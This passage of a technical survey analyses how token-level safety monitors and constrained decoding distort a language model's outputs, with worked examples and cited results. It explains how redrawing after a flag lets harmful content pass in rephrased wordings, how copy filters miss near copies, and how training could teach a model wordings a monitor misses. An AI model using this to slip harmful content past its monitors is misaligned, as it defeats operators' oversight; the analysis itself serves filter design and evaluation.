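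A small example shows what each rule does to the distribution. A model writes two letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. The monitor allows every first letter. After an A it flags everything, after a B it allows only A, and after a C it allows everything. Four responses pass, and the target gives each a probability of 1/4.

| What the system does | BA | CA, CB and CC, each | Other output |
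|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw, then emit a flagged letter after A | 1/3 | 1/9 | flagged response, 1/3 |
| Redraw, then delete the A and start again | 1/2 | 1/6 | none |
| Redraw, then cut the text off after A | 1/3 | 1/9 | fragment "A", 1/3 |
| Redraw, then refuse after A | 1/3 | 1/9 | refusal, 1/3 |
| Refuse at the first flag, without redrawing | 1/9 | 1/9 | refusal, 5/9 |
| Target distribution | 1/4 | 1/4 | none |

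With any of the four rules that redraw first, BA is three times as likely as CA, although the two are equally likely under the target distribution. Refusing at the dead end keeps flagged text from reaching the user but does not correct the relative probabilities of the completed responses. Those match the target only if the system refuses at the first flag, which in this example would make it refuse more than half the time.

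### Running out of tokens

A limit on response length can create dead ends that the rule alone would not. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps writing opening braces in a JSON object. The rule allows each brace because enough closing braces could still follow, but eventually too few tokens remain to close them all.

Their solution is a look-ahead mask. They write the format as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which tokens lead from one state to another. The algorithm works backwards from the token limit, marking the states from which the model can still complete a valid output in the remaining tokens. During generation, the mask allows only tokens that lead to a marked state.

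On 1,000 function-calling tasks with four partial responses in parallel, ordinary masking produced valid JSON 95.26% of the time and valid Python-like calls 98.12% of the time. The look-ahead mask reached 100% on both. Generation took 1.10 times as long with the look-ahead mask as with no mask, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary masking.

The look-ahead mask does not improve the distribution in the same way, because it still only allows or forbids each token. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes three binary digits, with all eight strings equally likely, under a rule that requires exactly one 1. A valid string can start with either 0 or 1, so looking ahead rules out neither, and 100 gets a probability of 1/2 instead of the target 1/3. On their database questions, a single response with the look-ahead mask was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 59.8% for ordinary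 masking.

Tight token limits make the difference between valid and good output easier to see. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) estimates the minimum number of tokens needed to finish and blocks any token after which the output would no longer fit. On 100 JSON tasks, with a limit 10% above the length of the correct answer, it always produced valid JSON. Existing methods did so in 1% to 36% of cases, mainly because the models spent tokens on extra spaces. But when Gemma2-2B used TruncProof and took the most probable allowed token at each step, only 21% of its outputs matched the correct answer. Outlines, an existing tool, matched 22% with only 36% valid, so almost all of the additional valid outputs were wrong. Searching through possible continuations raised TruncProof's match rate to 58%, but each token took about twenty times as long to generate.

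Asadulaev (2026), in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, proves that a similar rule is the least restrictive one that guarantees valid output under every feasible limit. All 90 JSON outputs were valid with the rule, but only 3 of 90 were valid without it. In a task to describe a conference, the output listed three attendees when the limit was 320 tokens and one, named only "Dr.", when it was 48. At 32 tokens, the attendee list, venue and city were all empty. The rule takes effect only when space is about to run out, whereas the target distribution would favour compact wording from the start.

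For a safety filter, the length limit matters mainly if the rule requires the response to include something, such as a closing brace or a warning at the end. A filter that only forbids content will normally pass a response that stops at the limit. Look-ahead masks need a rule simple enough to write as an automaton, and a neural classifier is too complex for that.

### Flags that come too early

A prefix monitor can also flag text that would have become harmless if the model had finished it. This can happen with an innocent word that begins with a banned one, or with a response that quotes a hateful claim to rebut it. If the monitor flags the quotation, it stops the response before the rebuttal. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes refusals of sensitive but harmless content to the monitor's lack of later context.

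No sampling correction can recover these responses, because any response the prefix monitor flags has zero probability under both Q and the target defined by that monitor. Importance weights cannot raise the probability of a response that Q never produces, and restart sampling discards it every time. Only a different monitor or a later check can let it through.

A prefix monitor can exclude many responses that a full-response monitor would pass. If the full-response monitor passes everything the prefix monitor passes, the total variation distance between their target distributions is the share of the full-response monitor's target that the prefix monitor flags. WildGuard-7B flagged 45% of safe responses when run sentence by sentence. If a prefix monitor flagged that share of the responses a full-response monitor passes, the distance would be 0.45, even with perfect sampling.

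A filter that waits for more evidence makes fewer such errors but can miss short harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues note that a single threshold reacts to isolated spikes in the score, while a rule that requires a long run of high scores can never flag a very short response. Such rules can still do well on benchmarks, because most test sets contain few short harmful answers. For their English monitor, they therefore considered only rules that could flag a harmful response of one to three tokens.

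Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on early flags for a monitor that flags h when V(h) falls below c, with V(h) defined by the verdict on the finished response. Among responses that would have passed, the next token has probability p(x|h) · V(hx)/V(h), so the average of (1 − V)/V after that token is at most

Σ p(x|h) · (1 − V(hx)) / V(h) = (1 − V(h)) / V(h).

The ratio therefore never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a non-negative quantity ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. V(h) falls below c only if the ratio rises above (1 − c)/c, so the share of passing responses that the monitor flags too early is at most

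c/(1 − c) · (1 − V0)/V0.

If V0 is 0.9, this is about 11% for a threshold of 0.5 and about 1% for a threshold of 0.1.

The proof requires exact values of V. Einbinder and colleagues use learned estimates, so they set c using a separate sample of safe responses, such that the filter interferes with at most a chosen share of them. The measured rate stayed close to that share. On HH-RLHF, a limit of 5% brought no improvement: 83% of responses were judged harmless, compared with 84% for the base model. A limit of 25% raised the harmless share to 89.5%, and a limit of 45% raised it to 93.5%, so the larger gain required changing almost half of the responses that were already safe. Some changes made responses worse. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested legal alternatives, while the filtered version began with a similar disclaimer and then described the weapon.

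## Why local rejection favours rephrased versions of the rejected content

By the time a monitor flags a word, the preceding text has often determined the content of the response. Local rejection keeps that text, so the model has to express the same content in different words. It usually can, because most content has many possible wordings. If one of them gets past the monitor, the user receives the content the operator wanted to block.

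Machine translation shows this clearly because the source sentence fixes the meaning before the model writes anything. *ParaBank* (2019) uses this to produce paraphrases of a sentence, forbidding or requiring particular words while a model translates. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023), the same behaviour was unwanted. Given lists of banned words, the English-to-Czech models produced other forms of those words. Training on word stems reduced the problem, but it persisted in many cases.

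### A worked example

Suppose that, for some prompt, the base model starts a harmful answer 10% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time. The monitor allows both openings, but flags 99% of the wordings of the harmful answer, weighted by probability, and passes every harmless answer. For simplicity, assume the model chooses the wording of the harmful answer in a single draw.

The allowed mass is 1 at the opening and 0.01 after a harmful opening, so V0 is 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.901. With probability 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.001, the base model writes a harmful answer that the monitor misses. The target distribution divides this probability by V0, which raises it to 0.11%. Local rejection divides it by the allowed mass after the harmful opening, which raises it to 0.001/0.01 = 10%.

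| Method | Harmless answer | Harmful, unflagged answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 99.89% | 0.11% | none |
| Local rejection | 90% | 10% | none |
| Stop-and-refuse | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |

Local rejection has removed every flagged wording, but a harmful answer is still exactly as likely as it would be without a filter. It is about 90 times as likely as under the target distribution, which is the ratio V0/∏ A(h) derived earlier, here 0.901/0.01. The harmful wordings that pass keep their relative probabilities, and only their total probability is wrong.

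Improving the monitor does not reduce the share of harmful answers under local rejection. If the monitor caught 99.9% of the harmful wordings, the target would contain 0.011% harmful answers, but local rejection would still produce 10%, now about 900 times as many. An operator who tested the monitor on its own would measure a tenfold improvement, even though users would get harmful answers as often as before.

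The result is the same when the wording spans many tokens. If it takes ten tokens and the monitor allows 63% of the probability at each, the product of the allowed probabilities is again about 0.01, and harmful answers again make up 10%. The system needs an average of about 16 draws to write those ten tokens, compared with 100 for the single choice.

### What the example assumes

The 10% figure holds only if the system can always reach a passing wording from a harmful opening. If passing wordings exist for only half of the harmful openings, only about 5% of responses are harmful and unflagged.

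A limit on the number of draws has a similar effect. Suppose the system draws up to k wordings and refuses if the monitor flags them all. The probability that it finds a harmful wording that passes is 1 − 0.99^k.

| Draws allowed | Harmful, unflagged answer | Refusal | Harmful share of completed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stop-and-refuse) | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.96% | 9.0% | 1.1% |
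| 40 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| No limit | 10% | none | 10% |

Each extra draw reduces refusals only by giving the harmful answer another chance to get past the monitor. If the system started over after k failures instead of refusing, the last column would give the harmful share of all its responses.

The example also assumes that a harmful opening always leads to a harmful answer. Real models sometimes change course and decline halfway through, and the more often they do, the fewer harmful answers local rejection produces. If the base model changed course after 1% of harmful openings, local rejection would produce harmful answers about 5% of the time, because the model would be about as likely to change course as to find a wording the filter misses. If it changed course after 10% of them, the figure would fall to 0.8%, which is still about eight times the 0.1%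 that exact sampling would produce.

The timing of the monitor's flag matters most. If the monitor flagged 99% of harmful answers at the opening, local rejection would redraw the choice between a harmful and a harmless answer and would match the target. If it flagged 90% at the opening and most of the rest later, local rejection would produce harmful answers 1.1% of the time, ten times the target.

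*NExT-Guard* (2026) measured how early three streaming monitors flag harmful responses. Annotators marked the explicitly harmful tokens in 300 responses, and the paper compared their positions with where each monitor first raised a flag. The paper's own monitor tended to flag close to the first marked token. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B often flagged earlier, which the paper attributes to oversensitivity to keywords. Early flags cause more false alarms, but they let a system that redraws discard a choice closer to the one that fixed the content. The first explicitly harmful word can still come long after the opening that made it likely, and the annotators did not mark that opening.

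### The banned-letter experiment

Melcer and colleagues tested the effect on ordinary prose with an easily checked rule. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct 25 prompts, each combining one of five writing tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, with an instruction to avoid one of the five vowels. Without a filter, the model broke the rule every time.

Local rejection removed the banned letter, but the word it belonged to often remained in some form. In instructions for tying a tie without the letter I, the model wrote "four and a half unches". In a history of artificial intelligence without the letter U, it called the subject "a field of" followed by the Russian for "computer science". Other outputs dropped letters until the text was barely readable, added accents, or used Cyrillic characters that look like Latin ones.

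Four AI researchers rated the outputs without knowing which method had produced them. They scored each output from 1 to 5 for quality and from 1 to 3 for how well it kept to the intent of the ban. An output that contained the banned letter automatically got a 1 for intent.

| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Intent of the ban (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Local rejection | 3.56 | 2.32 |
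| Melcer and colleagues' backtracking method | 4.52 | 2.84 |

The backtracking method can return to a much earlier token after a flag, so it can replace the phrase that made the banned word necessary. Both filtered methods used the same prompts, so the instruction to avoid the letter cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

The evidence is still limited. Each of the 25 outputs per method got only one rating, and the difference in intent scores is about two and a half standard errors. The experiment also provides little evidence about the target distribution, because the exact sampler in the comparison usually reached its computation limit after a few words, and some raters scored these fragments as violating the intent of the ban.

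A second test in the same paper, on program code, did include usable samples from an exact method. The monitor flagged names that the program had not defined, such as invented functions, but let doubtful cases pass. The researchers ran the finished programs and counted those that failed because of an undefined name. The results below cover the tasks where the filter changed at least one output.

| Model | No filter | Local rejection | Exact sampling |
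|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, 15 billion parameters | 16.9% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion parameters | 20.0% | 10.9% | 4.8% |

The two filtered methods used the same model and monitor, but two to three times as many errors got past the monitor with local rejection. This is the closest available measurement of the effect. The analogy with harmful content is imperfect because an undefined name is a mistake, which the model can't rephrase the way it could rephrase a harmful idea.

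### Filters against copying

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a more realistic case, a filter called MemFree that is designed to stop a model from reproducing its training data. MemFree uses a list of ten-token sequences that are common in the training data and removes any next token that would complete one of them. The model then picks another token and continues from the same prefix.

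The filter prevented exact copies of the listed sequences and made most memorised passages less similar to the original. But the open GPT-Neo models sometimes produced near copies with spelling errors, different punctuation or synonyms. In these failures the filter had changed only a few tokens, for instance one after every ten. After each change, the model can follow the original for nine more tokens before the filter can reject another. For 0.16% of prompts, the filtered text was noticeably closer to the original than the unfiltered text.

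*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) retested this filter on three much larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, using openings from 16 copyrighted novels. It compared each model with a safer one trained only on openly licensed text and measured how much of the gap in copying between them the filter closed. The filter closed at least 75% of the gap in only one of six model pairs. In that pair, its text scored 3.18 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.02 for the paper's own method. *SCOPE* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that paraphrases and minor edits can bypass the filter.

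Neither experiment shows how much of this copying comes from redrawing. Ippolito et al. always took the most probable remaining token, so they did not sample from Q. He et al. built each list of forbidden sequences from a single retrieved passage, so their filter may have missed text copied from other passages. A prompt taken from a memorised text can also make nearly every likely continuation a copy, so even the target distribution may consist largely of near copies.

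### Banned phrases and safety classifiers

In more recent studies, the system returns to the start of a banned word or phrase and resamples from there. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 194 Italian cards from the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using a list of related ones. Gemma-3-4b used a banned word in 52.1% of its descriptions without a ban and in none with the filter. People still guessed the right word from 38.1% of the filtered descriptions, compared with 23.4% when the researchers only asked the model in the prompt to avoid the banned words.

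The filter banned related words but not the word that players had to guess, and some models then used that word more often. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, the share of descriptions that gave away the answer rose from 4.1% to 12.4%. This resembles a model rephrasing a harmful answer in words that the monitor does not cover. But the models always chose the most probable token, and the researchers did not compare the results with the target distribution.

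In creative writing, rephrasing can be the aim. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler for removing phrases that models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper". The sampler returns to the first token of a banned phrase, lowers its probability and redraws. It removed all listed phrases, even with a list of 8,000, and the judged quality of the writing rose slightly. Banning tokens throughout the text caused misspellings and incoherence, and quality fell to 28 out of 100 on the longest list. The researchers counted only the listed phrases, so they did not measure how often the same cliché returned in other words.

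*CARE* provides the most direct evidence on safety classifiers. In the simplest variant of its buffer method, the system redraws a flagged block of 40 tokens up to five times, using the same model and settings. On BeaverTails, a set of safety-testing prompts, 12.28% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses were harmful without intervention and 10.06% were harmful with redrawing. The rate of harmful responses stayed at more than four-fifths of its original level, even though the system went back much further than one token. This suggests that the prompt or the text before the deleted block had usually determined the content already.

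Changing the context helped more than redrawing. The harmful share fell to 6.09% when the system began the replacement text with an apology that interrupts the answer, and to 4.53% when it also prompted the model to criticise what it had written. With the second method, deleting longer blocks worked better than retrying short ones. Up to 28 retries of 20 tokens left the harmful share at about 4.5%, while single retries of up to 60 tokens reduced it to about 1%.

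However, these figures don't measure how many harmful answers got past the monitor in a new wording. The same classifier flagged text and later counted the harmful responses, so it counted any harmful wording it missed as harmless. The system let text through when all retries failed, so the remaining 10.06% consists of responses that the classifier still recognised as harmful, and the true harmful share may be higher.

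None of these measurements from 2025 and 2026 isolates the effect of redrawing on a safety monitor. One reason may be that researchers usually evaluate streaming monitors as a way to stop a response. *FreoStream*, for example, defines them as blocking generation at the first unsafe token, so there is no redrawn text to examine.

### Three causes of unflagged harmful text

A harmful response that has passed the monitor looks the same whatever caused it. The sampler may have moved probability to it, which is a sampling error. It may also have passed because the monitor misses such responses or because someone prompted or trained the model to avoid detection, but neither of these is a sampling error.

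In the worked example, 10% of responses under local rejection are harmful and unflagged. Exact sampling would reduce this to 0.11%, which remains because the monitor fails to flag those responses. The sampler causes the other 9.89 percentage points, and restarting after each flag would remove them. Only a better monitor can reduce the remaining 0.11%.

The monitor in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot missed some near copies. When Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot, an optional filter blocked suggestions that overlapped with public code by about 150 characters. Given unaltered passages from a public dataset, Copilot sometimes produced copies with small errors or different capitalisation, which passed the filter. GitHub had not published the exact mechanism, but the filter appeared to judge whole suggestions. If so, these near copies were part of the target distribution, and exact sampling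 would have kept them.

The researchers also obtained memorised code by prompting Copilot for a different style. Such a prompt changes the base model's probabilities, as does training a model to avoid detection. Suppose the model in the example still starts a harmful answer 10% of the time but now chooses wordings that the monitor catches only half the time. Local rejection still produces 10% harmful answers, while exact sampling now produces 5.3%, up from 0.11%, so correcting the sampler removes less than half of the harmful answers.

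Training can also build the sampler's error into the model. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12b to prefer their sampler's replacements to the first tokens of the banned phrases. The trained model used 83% to 92% fewer of the phrases with no filter running. This is the desired result for overused phrases, but similar training with a safety monitor might teach a model to use the harmful wordings that the monitor misses. Exact sampling from the new model would not undo that training.

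An operator can measure how much the sampler contributes to harmful answers by running the same prompts with stop-and-refuse and with local rejection, then having people or a separate classifier look for harmful answers among the completed responses. Stop-and-refuse serves as the baseline because its completed responses follow the target distribution. In the example, 10,000 runs of each would yield about 10 harmful answers with stop-and-refuse and about 1,000 with local rejection. To detect a model that avoids the monitor, the operator must instead compare the share of the model's harmful answers that the monitor misses before and after the change in prompt or training.

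## Predicting whether a partial response will pass

Local rejection accepts every token the monitor allows, including tokens that will probably lead to a flag later. A system could correct for this at every step, and would never need to restart, if it had the probability V that the full response will pass given each candidate token. Computing V exactly is infeasible for most rules and models, so researchers have built predictors that estimate it. Small errors in these estimates can add up to a large error over a long response.

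### The exact correction

To sample from the target distribution, a system draws each next token x after a prefix h with probability

p(x|h) · V(hx) / V(h).

This is the formula for P*(x|h) that Bayes' rule gave earlier. Multiplying it over all the steps of a passing response y cancels every V except V0 and the last one, which is 1, so the product is P(y)/V0, which equals P*(y).

In the two-letter example from Melcer and colleagues, where the monitor flags only AA, the probability V of passing is 1/2 after an A, 1 after a B and 3/4 at the start. The first letter is therefore A with probability (1/2 · 1/2)/(3/4) = 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. After an A the next letter must be B, and after a B both letters have probability 1/2, so AB, BA and BB each have probability 1/3, as they should. Local rejection starts with an A half the time. Weighting by V lowers this to 1/3, one letter before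 the monitor could flag anything.

In the earlier example of a model that starts a harmful answer 10% of the time, V is 0.01 after a harmful opening and 1 after a harmless one. The correction lowers the probability of a harmful opening to 0.1 · 0.01/0.901, or 0.11%, so the model rarely has a harmful answer to rephrase.

Local rejection can produce these probabilities with a small change. The system accepts a drawn token x with probability V(hx), rather than accepting every allowed token, and draws again if it rejects x. Each draw then yields an accepted x with probability p(x|h) · V(hx), and the average number of draws per accepted token is 1/V(h).

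V has several names. Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality, and Nie and colleagues call it future validity. In work influenced by reinforcement learning it is a value function, and in sequential Monte Carlo it is the optimal twist. Probability theorists call the reweighting a Doob h-transform, where h is the function V, not a prefix. The transform also works for models that do not write from left to right. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) applies it to masked diffusion models, which start with every position masked and fill in the tokens over several steps.

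### Why V is hard to compute

V can be computed backwards from finished responses, where it is 1 or 0, using V(h) = Σ p(x|h) · V(hx). But the number of prefixes grows exponentially with length. Dynamic programming avoids this by computing V once for a whole group of prefixes when they have the same continuation probabilities and outcomes. A bracket checker's verdict on a continuation depends only on which brackets are still open, but a language model's probabilities depend on the exact text, so its prefixes rarely fall into such groups. *LatticeBridge* (2026) describes this problem for a recurrent network. The rule has finitely many states, but the network's hidden state is continuous, so no finite table covers every case.

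The rule can make V hard to compute even when the model is trivial. Suppose a model writes n letters from an alphabet of k, with all strings equally likely, and a context-free grammar decides which strings pass. Multiplying V0 by kⁿ gives the number of permitted strings of length n. Counting these strings is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Nie and colleagues use this argument to prove that computing V exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars.

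V can be computed exactly when the set of passing responses is small. Nie and colleagues did this for five JSON formats by working backwards through a tree, which had 4,232 nodes for the largest format. Reweighting by the exact V reduced the total variation distance from the target distribution to zero, up to rounding error, on all five.

Simulation gives exact samples but saves no computation. A system could draw a token x, let the base model finish the response, and keep x only if the finished response passes. This accepts x with probability V(hx), as required. But a response that passes is already a sample from the target's continuations of h, and getting one takes 1/V(h) attempts on average, so the procedure is the same as restart sampling from h.

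*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system needs roughly as many attempts as restart sampling unless it learns something about V before a response is complete. The proof covers a closely related problem, in which the target favours high-scoring responses instead of excluding all others. An algorithm that can score only finished responses has to score a number of them proportional to the largest ratio between the target's probability and the base model's. For a filter that passes or fails each response, this ratio is 1/V0, which is also the average number of attempts restart sampling needs.

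### FUDGE: learning from finished texts

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to estimate V. They took complete texts labelled by whether they had the desired property, and gave each prefix of a text the same label as the full text. A prefix that can turn out either way appears with both labels, so a classifier trained to output probabilities learns how often that prefix's label is positive. If the texts are samples from the base model and the labels are the monitor's verdicts, that frequency is V(h).

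During generation, the system takes the base model's 200 most probable next tokens and runs the classifier on the prefix extended by each one. It multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's output, rescales the products to sum to one, and samples a token. The classifiers were small recurrent networks, so running them 200 times per token was practical. The system cannot guarantee that the finished text has the property, because the classifier is only approximate and never gives a bad token a probability of exactly zero.

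The task closest to a pass/fail filter was completing rhyming couplets. Given the first line of the final couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, GPT-2 Medium had to write a second line that had the right metre, rhymed with the first, and ended a sentence. A program checked all three conditions. The model alone never succeeded, but with FUDGE it succeeded 44% of the time. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time. Shakespeare's own second lines passed only 45% of the time because the checker rejected loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations.

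One of the couplets shows the classifier looking ahead. The line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the model could already have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

Yang and Klein also steered the model towards topics such as space or politics, using a list of words for each topic. On average, each text contained 0.22 related words outside the list with the base model and 0.59 with FUDGE. A simpler method that only raised the probability of the listed words at the next token averaged 0.14, because it often repeated those words. In pairwise comparisons, human raters judged 78% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 16% for the base model.

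These experiments measured success, quality and diversity, but not the distance from the target distribution. The estimates also differed from V for several reasons. For couplets, the system multiplied separate predictions for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, which is correct only if the three are independent given the prefix. For topics, it scaled down the log-probabilities of the listed words, because a text on a topic need not contain all of them. For the third task, making translations more formal, the classifier was trained on a separate collection of labelled sentences, not on the translation model's output. The formality score still rose from 0.45 to 0.51 and the translations became slightly more accurate, so an estimate can be useful without being a good estimate of V.

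### GeDi: Bayes' rule with two language models

Running a classifier on every candidate becomes expensive when the vocabulary is large. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, got estimates for the whole vocabulary at once by using a language model as the classifier. They trained it to write text of a desired class after one code and text of an undesired class after another, which gives two sets of probabilities, p(h|good) and p(h|bad). Bayes' rule then gives

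P(good|h) = P(good) · p(h|good) / [ P(good) · p(h|good) + P(bad) · p(h|bad) ].

A language model computes probabilities for every possible next token in one pass, so two passes are enough to score every candidate. Adding a guide with 345 million parameters to a main model with 1.5 billion increased the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds.

This formula would give V exactly if p(h|good) were the probability that a response from the target distribution starts with h, p(h|bad) were the same probability for the base model's failing responses, and P(good) were V0. The target starts with h with probability P(h) · V(h)/V0, where P(h) is the base model's probability of writing h, so the numerator would be P(h) · V(h). The denominator would be P(h), so the ratio would be V(h).

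GeDi does not meet these conditions. The two classes for its toxicity guide came from online comments, split evenly between toxic and non-toxic text. The formula therefore gives the probability that a comment from this collection is non-toxic, which is weak evidence of what the base model will write next.

Krause and colleagues also found that normalising by length made the method work better on texts of varying length. They raised p(h|good) and p(h|bad) to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a scale learned in training. This averages the evidence over the text instead of adding it up. Suppose the first 99 tokens are equally likely under both classes, and the 100th is 1,000 times as likely under the bad one. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives a 0.1% probability that the text is good. With length normalisation and α = 1, the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 1,000^(1/100),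 or about 1.07, and the estimate is 48%.

When choosing a token, GeDi multiplies the main model's probability by the estimate raised to the power 30. This counteracts some of the dilution, but it would distort the result even if every estimate were exact. If V were 0.9 after one token and 0.8 after another, the correct reweighting would favour the better token by a factor of 1.125. The exponent raises this factor to 34. GeDi also does not sample from a distribution, because it removes many tokens with low estimates and then always takes the most probable one left, with a penalty for repetition.

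GeDi reduced toxicity without any loss of quality. Raters scored 100 texts per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and the average fell from 1.45 to 1.17. But the toxicity guide at first produced some very short texts that stopped in the middle of a sentence. Krause and colleagues suggest that the guide could assign a high probability to "non-toxic" only once a text had ended, which made the model more likely to end it early.

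The target distribution also favours stopping, but usually far less. If V is 0.99 for continuing and 1 for stopping, the correct reweighting favours stopping by 1%. If the guide instead estimates 0.9 for continuing and the exponent is 30, its reweighting favours stopping by a factor of 24. Krause and colleagues fixed this by manually raising the prior probability that a text is non-toxic.

### Later predictors

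Learned predictors from 2025 and 2026 mostly follow FUDGE's approach. Rohatgi and colleagues had the base model complete many prefixes, then trained small networks to predict the outcome by minimising squared error. With enough data, this also leads to V. In one test, a small language model completed strings of nested brackets from an unusual opening, and only 2.8% of the completions were valid. Reweighting token by token with a predictor trained on 10,000 completions raised this to 58.0%. Einbinder and colleagues' threshold filter uses a similar predictor.

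For rules about format, an alternative is to calculate V with a simpler model in place of the base model, such as a hidden Markov model, which moves among a finite number of hidden states and emits a token at each step. If a finite automaton describes the rule, the chance of passing under this model depends only on the hidden state, the automaton's state and the number of tokens left, so a backward recursion can compute it exactly. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) uses these probabilities to reweight a large model's next tokens.

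Two papers extend the approach to more complex rules. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) covers rules that need a stack, such as those for nested brackets. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) covers nondeterministic automata, which can describe some rules far more compactly than deterministic ones. Its algorithm is randomised, and with high probability all its estimates along a response are within a chosen percentage of the correct value. That value is the hidden Markov model's pass probability, which can differ from the base model's. Like look-ahead masks, these methods cannot handle a neural safety classifier directly.

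The option that takes the least compute is to look one token ahead and use the allowed mass A(hx) as the estimate of V(hx). On the 988 bracket strings, Nie and colleagues used their toy language model to compare this estimate with ones that take more compute. Compute here means the number of extra runs of the language model for each token it writes.

| Estimate of V(hx) | Total variation distance from the target | Extra model runs per token |
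|---|---|---|
| 1 for every allowed token (local rejection) | 0.418 | 0 |
| A(hx), approximated with the current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| A(hx), exact | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Share of 4 simulated continuations that pass | 0.047 | 43.2 |
| Share of 8 simulated continuations that pass | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact V | 0.014 | 0, after advance computation |

Exact values leave no error, so the 0.014 in the last row is sampling noise. Simulation comes close to this result but is far too slow for ordinary use. The approximate look-ahead takes little extra compute, but on three JSON formats it slightly increased the distance, for example from 0.575 to 0.622.

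The look-ahead estimate can be much too high when a flag is several tokens away. In the version of the harmful-answer example where the wording takes ten tokens, the estimate after a harmful opening is 0.63, while V is about 0.01. With this estimate, harmful answers that pass the monitor would make up 6.5% of responses, compared with 10% under local rejection and 0.11% under the target.

### How errors grow with length

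A small error at each token can have a large effect over a whole response. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the model writes a, b or c with equal probability at each step, and a response passes if it contains no c. Under the target distribution, a and b each appear half the time. If the predictor is exact except that it overestimates V by 10% whenever the last letter is an a, then a gets probability 1.1/2.1 at every step, or 52.4% instead of 50%.

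The total variation distance for a single letter is only 0.024. Over 400 letters, the expected number of a's rises from 200 to about 209.5, with a standard deviation of 10. This shift of nearly one standard deviation puts the total variation distance between the two distributions over the number of a's at about 0.37. The distance between the distributions over whole responses is the same, because all strings with the same number of a's are equally likely under either distribution.

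| Length | Distance with a 1% overestimate | Distance with a 10% overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

The distance grows with the square root of the length until it approaches 1. Individual responses can be affected more severely. At 4,000 letters, the strings in which at most half the letters are a's make up at least half of the target's probability, but the reweighted sampler produces each of them at most 1/90 as often as it should.

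In this example, rejecting each c and redrawing gives exactly the target distribution, because V is the same after an a and after a b. Using a predictor that is at most 10% off therefore makes the result worse than using no predictor. A predictor can still improve the result greatly when V varies by much more than the predictor's error, as in the example with harmful openings.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove an upper bound. If every estimate is within a factor κ of the true V, then over n tokens the total variation distance is at most

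n · √(2 log κ).

With an error of 10%, each token adds 0.44 to this bound, so from the third token onwards the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

A tighter bound follows from the KL divergence. At each step, the sampler multiplies the target's next-token probabilities by the ratios of estimated to true V and rescales. The logarithms of these ratios lie in an interval of width 2 log κ. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, the KL divergence added at each step is then at most (2 log κ)²/8, or ½(log κ)². Summing over n steps and applying Pinsker's inequality, which says that total variation distance is at most √(½ KL), gives a total variation distance of at most

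½ · √n · log κ.

This has the same square-root growth as the example. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 over 400 tokens would require estimates within about 1% of the true values.

Trained predictors are rarely that accurate. Rohatgi and colleagues tested token-by-token reweighting on twelve unusual openings of bracket strings, using the exact rule at the last position so every output was valid. They compared the positions of opening brackets in these outputs with those in exact samples. The summed differences ranged from 0.24 to 0.54, even though the completions were only 17 tokens long.

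### Where V is small

The bound of Nie and colleagues uses the absolute error instead of the ratio. Suppose every estimate for an allowed token is within δ of the true V(hx). The average of V(hx) over allowed tokens, weighted by their probabilities under local rejection, is V(h)/A(h). If δ is smaller than this average, the total variation distance for the next token is at most

δ / ( V(h)/A(h) − δ ).

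With δ equal to 0.01, the bound is about 0.011 when the average is 0.9, but it reaches 1 when the average is 0.02, because only the ratios between the estimates affect the choice of token. If V is 0.001 after each of two equally likely tokens and the predictor gives 0.011 for one of them, that token's probability rises from 50% to 92%. If V were 0.9 after both, the same error would raise it only to 50.3%. The bound is therefore weakest near dead ends, where a correction is most needed. Nie and colleagues also give a bound for relative errors. If every estimate is within a fraction ε of the true value, the distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), however small V is.

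Standard training does little to ensure small relative errors. An estimate of 0.01 when the true value is 0.0001 is a hundred times too high, but it adds almost nothing to the squared error. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation of the target from a bound on the absolute error alone. A small average relative error on the base model's own responses is not enough either. When V0 is low, few of those responses pass, so a predictor can have a small average error and still be wrong about the responses the target would produce.

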